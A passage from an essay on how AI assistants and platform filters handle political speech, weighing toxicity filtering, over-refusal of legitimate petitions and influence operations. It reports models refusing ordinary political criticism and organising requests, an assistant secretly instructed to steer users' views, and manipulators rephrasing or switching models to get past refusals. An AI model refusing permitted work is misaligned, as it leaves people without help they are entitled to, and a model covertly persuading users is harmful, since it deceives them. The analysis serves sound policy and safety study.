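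Sometimes even the user doesn't notice the error, because an assistant can write something neutral instead of openly refusing. A tenant who has never written a petition may accept a bland draft without realising that the assistant has left out the complaint.

### How removing toxic posts changes a discussion

If a platform removes angry posts, the debate might lose only some swearing, or it might lose subjects that people tend to be angry about. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) measured this in a working paper, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, using 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of US Twitter users. They scored each tweet with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, which gives a number from 0 to 1 that is roughly the share of people who would find the message toxic. They then simulated a stricter platform by deleting every tweet that scored above a threshold.

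To measure the change, they had a language model turn each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, chosen so that tweets with similar meanings get similar numbers. One can picture every tweet as a point, and the whole debate as a cloud of points. The researchers compared the cloud before and after the deletions using the Bhattacharyya distance, which in its standard form is

D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[ det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂) ].

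Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the two clouds, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how widely each one spreads in every direction, and Σ is the average of Σ₁ and Σ₂. The first term grows when the centre moves, and the second grows when the spread changes. If the clouds have the same centre and spread, D is zero.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each tweet is represented by one number. These numbers have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and deleting the toxic tweets leaves the average at 0 but halves the variance. The first term is then zero. The average of the two variances is 0.75, so the second term is ½ ln(0.75/√0.5), or about 0.03. The centre of the debate is unchanged, but some of the tweets far from it are gone.

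In the real data, the simulation deleted 3% of the tweets at a threshold of 0.8. This changed the debate about as much as deleting four of its 67 topics at random, which removed 6% of the tweets. The narrower spread accounted for about 96% of the change. Deleting the same number of tweets at random had practically no effect. To set an upper limit, Habibi and colleagues deleted the same number of tweets, choosing those furthest from the centre. Toxicity-based removal caused about a fifth as much distortion.

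Tweets insulting political figures were the most affected, followed by those about racism and Donald Trump. Black Lives Matter, the police and protests were also among the twenty most affected topics. The pattern held with other language models, with OpenAI's moderation scores instead of Perspective's, and in samples of German and Italian tweets.

Toxic language takes up part of the cloud, so deleting it must change the shape, and that change alone is no cause for concern. To test whether this explained the distortion, Habibi and colleagues mathematically removed the differences associated with toxicity and repeated the deletions. The distortion was smaller but still substantial, which suggests that some of the lost content was about something other than abuse.

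The measure doesn't show whether the loss was bad. It treats every tweet alike by design, so removing a network of fake accounts would also count as distortion. The simulation also leaves out how people react: toxic posts can drive others out of a discussion, and removing them might bring in views that were missing before. The tweets had already survived Twitter's own moderation, so the results reflect the effect of adding a stricter filter to it.

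The researchers also tried having GPT-4o mini rewrite every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5 in more civil language instead of deleting it. Average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and rewriting the tweets changed the debate less than deleting them did. This advantage was small for the most toxic tweets, many of which contained little besides insults, and grew as the researchers lowered the threshold. It was also smallest on topics where abuse was part of the usual vocabulary. A statistical model predicted that the rewritten tweets would get slightly more likes and retweets than the originals.

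The rewritten tweets scored 0.97 out of a maximum of 1 on a standard measure of similarity to the originals, but such scores can be high simply because texts share generic features. In one of the paper's examples, an obscene tweet accusing the Mexican government of ruining a beautiful country became a complaint that its members were "all making poor choices". By Srinivasan's argument about anger, this removes much of the point, because poor choices don't necessarily wrong anybody. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can change the meaning and that users may find it intrusive or manipulative. If a platform did it without asking, it would be attributing words to the tenants that they hadn't written.

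### Whether people hold back

Filters can also discourage people from sending messages in the first place. A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they expect it to be blocked or punished. The UN Human Rights Committee uses the term for the effect of charging someone with criminal defamation and then delaying the trial, since the threat alone can keep people quiet. Surveillance can have a similar effect. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur report the impact of digital surveillance* describes an April 2026 report on how digital surveillance undermines the freedoms of assembly and association. Losing an account is much less frightening than having the police know who attended a protest, so the effects may not be equally large.

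Posts that people decided not to write are hard to count, but a rule change can provide indirect evidence of them. After the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should allow the Iranian slogan "marg bar Khamenei", Instagram posts containing it rose by 29%, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), which summarises the Board's own report. Some of those posts may have come from people who had previously kept quiet. But the number would also rise if Meta stopped removing posts that people were already writing, or if more Iranians were protesting. The increase suggests that the old rule suppressed some political speech, but it does not show how much of that speech people had withheld out of fear.

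The penalties give people a reason to be careful. The person who posted the Khamenei cartoon lost the ability to post in groups for thirty days, and an organiser who depends on Facebook groups might well avoid a slogan to avoid the same penalty. People can also disguise their wording, but misspelling "Palestine" to get past a filter makes a post harder to find for supporters who search for the word.

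A chilling effect can also come from the speech that filters are meant to stop. The OSCE declaration warns that people can use deepfakes to discourage women, especially journalists and politicians, from taking part in public life. If the landlord's agents flooded the tenants' group with abuse from fake accounts, some members would probably stop posting, and a filter that removed the abuse might increase the amount of speech in the group.

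Researchers could measure the effect of an assistant's refusals quite directly by recruiting people who already want to write to their council, having the assistant refuse a random half of them, and checking a week later how many in each half had sent a letter.

### Whether alternatives make refusals harmless

There is a fairly strong case that refusals by assistants do little harm to free expression. People organised petitions long before chatbots existed, and an assistant that won't write a flyer doesn't stop anyone from printing one. Withholding help is different from removing speech that somebody has already published. Tenants who are refused a flyer can rephrase the request, switch to another assistant or write it themselves.

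Rephrasing probably works best when a filter reacts to tone. The rewritten tweets suggest that many angry messages could get past a toxicity classifier if they were worded more politely, though they would lose some of their meaning. Rephrasing works less well when a filter reacts to a message's purpose. In the 2026 paired-prompt study, several models reacted to organising itself, and any rewording of a call to gather still asks people to gather.

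Switching tools helps if the second tool makes different mistakes. Suppose three assistants each refuse 20% of petition requests. If their refusals are unrelated, all three will refuse the same request 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all refuse the same requests, the figure stays at 20%. The Oversight Board's results fall between these two cases. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick, so even a user whom several other models had refused could get one written. But the ten models together refused 45% of the requests for criticism of Chinese targets, so someone protesting against Beijing would be more likely to meet a second refusal than someone protesting against London.

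Users also need to know that another tool would behave differently, and they don't always choose the model. The Oversight Board stresses that the same model can power a company's own chatbot, a bank's customer service, a coding assistant and an independent developer's writing app. If the model refuses political criticism, all of these products may refuse it, and their developers may find that hard to override. A tenants' association that writes its newsletters in such an app might switch to another product without realising that it uses the same model.

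This argument remains a plausible inference, because the Board tested the underlying models and not the products built on them. Its experiment offers some support, since most of the models refused some requests even though the Board had told them to do exactly as the user asked, an instruction much like one an app developer might write. A developer who gave more specific instructions about petitions and protests might get fewer refusals.

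Writing the text oneself is the most dependable alternative, but it is harder for some people than for others. The landlord can pay a public relations firm. The tenants' organiser may work nights, have dyslexia or write English as a third language, and could spend an evening on a letter that the firm would finish in half an hour. The OSCE declaration treats fair access to AI as part of equal freedom of expression, partly because AI can help marginalised groups and people with disabilities take part in public life. However, this unequal burden is inferred from people's circumstances, and the refusal rates reported earlier don't measure it.

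A filter that people can easily get round is also harder to justify. If the tenants can do it by rewording a request or opening another app, so can the landlord's agents, who have more money and a stronger motive. The filter then burdens honest users little but also prevents little manipulation, and a restriction that doesn't work fails the proportionality test. A company might reasonably reply that small obstacles still matter to anyone who wants ten thousand fake letters instead of one, but that supports checks on mass production more than refusing to write a single petition.

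These alternatives help much less when a platform removes a post. The tenants can rewrite it in ten minutes, but if their neighbours are all in one Facebook group, posting it elsewhere won't reach them by Thursday. They could still knock on sixty doors, but a protest movement spread across a country couldn't reach people that way.

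## Can the errors be reduced without letting real manipulation through?

Some of the errors look avoidable with little loss of caution. In the Oversight Board's tests, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro refused at most 1% of the requests to criticise governments in speech-permissive places, but refused 91% and 96% of the requests for material justifying or depicting violence. A model can help with ordinary political criticism and still be careful about violence. However, the two models that never refused a flyer or limerick, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, also refused the fewest requests about violence, at 72% and 73%. Manipulation is harder to handle than violence because a forged letter can contain the same words as a real one, and some measures that would expose a forger would also expose or obstruct honest campaigners.

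### The case for caution

Companies catch real manipulators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites, with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, to a French advertising agency that apparently took whichever political side its clients paid for. It linked about a thousand fake accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysia, to a technology firm in Istanbul. In Kenya, a pro-government operator prepared fake grassroots posts for the 2027 election.

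Anthropic found little or no genuine engagement with most of this material, which reached its widest audiences when state media carried it, as a radio station did in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) suggests that the popularity of the accounts doing the posting mattered more than the use of AI. But both companies can describe only the operations they caught. Anthropic also stopped several before they could build an audience, so the safeguards may partly explain why the material reached so few people.

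A fake campaign can closely resemble a real one. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), people probably based in China used ChatGPT to pose as Americans and complain that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Their posts linked to real news stories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the posts spread meaningfully beyond the operation.

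Many real Americans were making the same complaint. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* cites a Gallup poll in which 71% opposed building data centres in their communities. It also reports that Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a giant data centre in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government, which both denied. O'Leary spoke of millions of dollars in Chinese money, but the tax documents of one group, Alliance for a Better Utah, showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. A filter that had learned to block the topic the fake Americans posted about would also have blocked the Utah groups.

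The danger also depends on whether AI-written messages change people's minds, and in conversation they can. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had chatbots argue with Americans about immigration and the minimum wage. In their first experiment, a conversation raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words, so some of the advantage may come from the extra time. None of the four chatbots in that experiment declined to persuade. One was Claude Sonnet 4, which at about the same time refused to write 42% of the controversial Facebook posts that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues requested.

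Chatbots seem to affect voting preferences less in the United States than in Canada and Poland. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in the other two countries produced shifts of about 10 points.

People in these experiments had to talk politics with a chatbot, which they may seldom do at home. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built an everyday assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant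 and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against them.

The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects would shift a hypothetical vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. One reason for the gap is that the subject never came up for 40% of the people in the secret group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, so some of it may have faded later. In a side experiment about social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations fell to 0.101 in three weeks.

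Only the secret arguments were manipulation under the definition used here; the open conversation was not. That is mildly reassuring, but a chatbot that steers its own users is a different threat from a landlord who forges letters. The closest evidence on letters comes from older models. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports experiments in which single messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 typically moved readers 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as messages by ordinary people. If that holds for letters, the landlord's forgeries would work mainly by making it seem that forty separate tenants had written them. However, these experiments measured what readers thought of a policy, and a councillor who receives forty letters also considers how many votes are at stake.

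### Testing both kinds of request

If a company tests only whether its assistant refuses manipulators, an assistant that refuses everyone gets a perfect score. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a better test, which combines 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content or civic resources. A model that refused everything would score only 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%.

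Sonnet's score means about one mistake in 600. Anthropic combined the two halves into one figure, so the score doesn't show whether the model helped a liar or refused an honest campaigner. Opus made no mistakes, but 300 legitimate requests are a fairly small sample. A model that wrongly refused 1% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on all 300 (0.99^300). In the earlier example of a million messages, a 1% error rate would mean 9,900 wrongful refusals, almost as many as the manipulative messages.

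The models did worse in longer tests, where a simulated manipulator worked towards an influence operation over several turns. Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. Anthropic doesn't mention matching tests in which an honest organiser builds a campaign step by step. Without them, a model could improve its score by treating anyone who asks for a slogan, then a letter, then a list of councillors as a suspect.

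Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation by themselves. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and a more restricted model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction. That result is a good reason not to remove safeguards altogether.

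A company can't establish how often honest people get refused by using only its own prompts. Anthropic decided which requests were legitimate and which responses were appropriate, so any gap in its idea of advocacy would affect both the model and the test. The requests were about elections and may not have included anything like a petition about mould. A separate classifier could also block a letter that the model was willing to write. In the independent paired-prompt study by Liu and colleagues, Opus 4.7 refused none of the requests set in democracies, which is encouraging, but any later model would need its own test.

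*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) was an outside test of an earlier generation of models. It used 20 test prompts for each of the companies' published rules for model behaviour, and AI judges decided whether the responses complied. GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's Model Spec 74% or 79% of the time (the paper gives both figures). It scored below its average on the rule against manipulating political views, while OpenAI's models did comparatively well on avoiding judgemental refusals. A company can evidently improve on one without improving on the other.

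However, more polite refusals are not necessarily less frequent. The rule on refusals required models to keep them short and never preach, but a model could follow it perfectly and still refuse every request for help with a petition.

The low score on political manipulation also needs some caution, because the AI judges could be very literal. On a rule about preventing imminent harm, they marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, since the rule called for disclaimers and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues blame that rule's wording, and the wording of the political manipulation rule may have affected its scores too.

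### Looking for deception

In the data centre case, a rule against deception would catch the fake Americans but not the Utah groups, which a rule about topic or tone would not do. OpenAI's investigators already take this approach. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions. Nothing in that definition would count against an angry petition or an open letter drive, although the company's usage policies still ban lobbying.

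Investigators can apply such a rule because they see more than one conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) recommends studying patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges with a model. Anthropic has also used clues from outside the text of the articles. It connected the 70 news sites to a single account partly because they shared hosting, and it found the operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from outside researchers.

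These cases show that investigators can find deception, but not how often they wrongly accuse someone. OpenAI's June 2026 report gives no figure for accounts banned by mistake. OpenAI also relies on data centres, so it has a stake in the debate that the accounts posing as Americans joined. Nothing suggests this affected its verdict, but a company that polices criticism of its own industry should let outsiders check its work.

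Giving a classifier one explicit written criterion is a promising way to reduce errors, but the results are mixed. To sort the responses in its study into refusals and non-refusals, the Oversight Board wrote a narrow definition of refusal for each type of prompt. People labelled examples, argued about the hard ones and refined the definitions. The final classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a new sample. But refusals are usually easy to spot because they tend to begin with something like "I can't".

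Intent is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues gave models one written criterion at a time, and the models still over-reacted to rude wording. When the rule about intent and the rule about practical instructions required different answers for the same text, the models often gave the same answer under both. A written criterion probably helps most when the text itself contains the answer. For example, a classifier can check whether a letter names the organisation behind it, but it can't verify from the letter that the organisation has any members.

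### Higher thresholds and human review

Raising a classifier's threshold may be worth the extra misses even for a company that worries mostly about manipulation. In the earlier example, a filter caught 90% of 10,000 manipulative messages and wrongly flagged 49,500 legitimate ones. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false alarms to 4,950. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the higher threshold still does less total harm as long as the filter catches at least 41% of the manipulative messages. These numbers are invented, and a company would have to measure how much manipulation its own filter missed at each threshold.

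People could then review the messages that remain in doubt, and a higher threshold makes careful review more practical. At three minutes each, checking the original filter's 58,500 flags would take 2,925 hours, while checking the stricter filter's flags, which would number fewer than 14,000, would take less than 700 hours.

Human reviewers do not always correct a classifier's mistakes. In the case of the Cuban protest video, they upheld the mistake four times. To catch such errors, reviewers would need to know the local politics and have the authority to apply exceptions. They would also need to work quickly, so a platform could first review posts that announce a date. For AI assistants, human review would also require the company's staff to read private conversations, and some organisers would rather have a request refused than allow that.

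### Questions and partial help

An assistant that suspects astroturfing can ask who will sign the letters instead of refusing outright. An honest organiser can answer in a few seconds and has a chance of getting help. The question does little to catch a determined forger, who can lie just as quickly.

Asking a question is more useful when the answer changes what the assistant writes. If the organiser says the letters come from the tenants' group, the assistant can put the group's name in the text. A forger would have to delete the name or keep up a false one. The assistant could also write a single template with space for each member's own experience, but decline to invent forty different tenants. This would still give real tenants most of the help they wanted, but the landlord's agents would have to invent the fake tenants themselves.

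Real operations show the limits of this approach. Anthropic reports that when Claude refused to name real people as militants in the Central African operation, the user switched to anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, the user negotiated milder wording after refusals and kept working towards the same goal. Manipulators can also take the work to another model, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that they may use different AI models for different parts of an operation.

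Some requests still deserve a plain refusal. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked it to edit reports on a wider set of covert operations, so there were much stronger grounds for suspicion than tone.

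An assistant that gives only partial help should say what it has left out, so that honest users can put it back.

### Notices, appeals and outside audits

The Oversight Board made several recommendations to AI companies after its study of flyers and limericks:

- Companies should publish how they respond to government demands that conflict with human rights law, and disclose requests that affect what their models write.
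- When a legal restriction, company policy or government pressure leads to a refusal or changes an answer, the user should get a clear notice that identifies the restriction and the country involved.
- Companies should look for restrictive speech laws that their models have learned to copy, and correct the problem at every stage from choosing training data to deployment.
- They should explain their approach to the businesses and governments that build products on their models.

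These recommendations are mainly about government censorship, but the notices would also help people whose requests an assistant wrongly flagged as manipulation. For example, if an organiser learns that a filter flagged a request because it seemed to hide its sponsor, they can add the group's name.

A useful notice has to be true, and models' explanations of their own refusals often aren't. A separate classifier could report which rule it had applied, because the company gave it a list of rules. When a refusal comes from training, there may be no specific rule to report, and the model may make one up. In that case it would be more honest to say that the request might be allowed and point the user to an appeal. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which Ahmed and colleagues tested, instead favored a brief apology and a statement that the model couldn't help, which avoids lecturing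 people but tells them very little.

Detailed notices also help forgers, who can change whatever gave them away. That is a reason not to publish a detector's exact thresholds, but a much weaker reason to hide which rule somebody supposedly broke, since the rules are already public.

AI companies have said little in response to the Board. Several gave no immediate reply to the Associated Press (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). A month later, Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*). The companies may still have made changes. Anthropic had already announced in April that it was reviewing how its models handle free expression with three outside organisations, including The Future of Free Speech.

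Outside audits can reveal problems that a company has missed or prefers not to discuss, though they don't fix a refusal by themselves. For example, no individual user could have established how Sonnet's refusals varied from one leader to another. A single audit soon goes out of date because models change so often, and the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* calls for continuous assessment by independent experts. Auditors would have to keep some prompts private, or developers could train models to pass the test without improving how they treat other petitions.

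### Identity checks and limits on volume

Where hidden identity is the problem, checking identities would make it harder for one person to pose as forty tenants. But it would also create a record of who asked for help with a protest, and governments look for such records. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes how a consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system that compiled dossiers on people from mobile operators' data. Iranian users built a browser extension that harvested people's identities from social networks.

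Manipulators could turn identity checks against dissidents. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) mentions thousands of fake accounts that reported dissidents' accounts to social media platforms. If enough complaints triggered an identity check, a dissident would have to hand over a passport or lose the account. A platform could reduce this danger by judging complaints on their evidence rather than their number.

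Using a pseudonym is different from astroturfing. A tenant who fears eviction may write to the council as "a resident of the third floor" without deceiving it about anything that matters. It becomes deceptive when the same tenant writes as forty residents. A platform can often check login records for this without learning anyone's legal name, though a family that shares a computer may look like one person with several accounts.

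Limits on volume need no identity check, but they can restrict honest groups and miss manipulators. If an assistant allows each account ten political letters a day, the limit stops the tenants' organiser, who asks for forty from one account, but not the landlord's agents, who ask for ten from each of four accounts. The Malaysian operation had about a thousand fake accounts, which suggests that professionals can spread work across accounts without much difficulty. A very high limit would affect fewer honest groups and might still slow down an amateur who wanted ten thousand letters, but it would also restrict a national campaign with ten thousand real supporters.

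Rules against tailoring messages to different groups face a similar objection. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes research suggesting that targeting may offer less advantage than politicians expect. If so, these rules prevent less harm than their supporters hope, but still stop the tenants from writing one letter for parents and another for pensioners.

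### The tenants' three texts

The assistant doesn't need to know why the tenants want the petition, and it can write it as angrily as they like. It can still question any factual claim that looks doubtful. If a tenant wants to add that the mould causes cancer, the assistant can ask for a source, because a false claim would mislead readers and give the landlord an easy reply.

For the template letter, the assistant can write one version with the group's name, the request for an inspection, and a space for each member to describe their own flat. If the organiser asks for forty finished letters, the assistant can ask what each member wants to say and offer to turn their notes into letters. It should decline to make up the missing experiences, and say that it is declining only that part. Collecting the notes takes the organiser an evening, which is a real burden, but it will probably make the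 letters better.

The call to gather makes one claim worth checking, that forty households have promised to come. The assistant can ask whether that number is right and then write the notice. When neighbours share it, the platform shouldn't remove it just because their posts are alike. If the accounts also show signs of being fake, a person should review the accounts before Thursday, and the platform should tell the group which rule is in question.

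None of this would reliably stop the landlord's agents. They could tell the assistant that they represent forty tenants, supply forty invented sets of notes, and send the letters by email, where no social platform would see them. The council could still catch them by checking the names and flat numbers on the letters and visiting or phoning some of the supposed writers. If ten of the forty letters it received were forged and it checked five at random, it would have about a 78% chance of picking at least one forgery.
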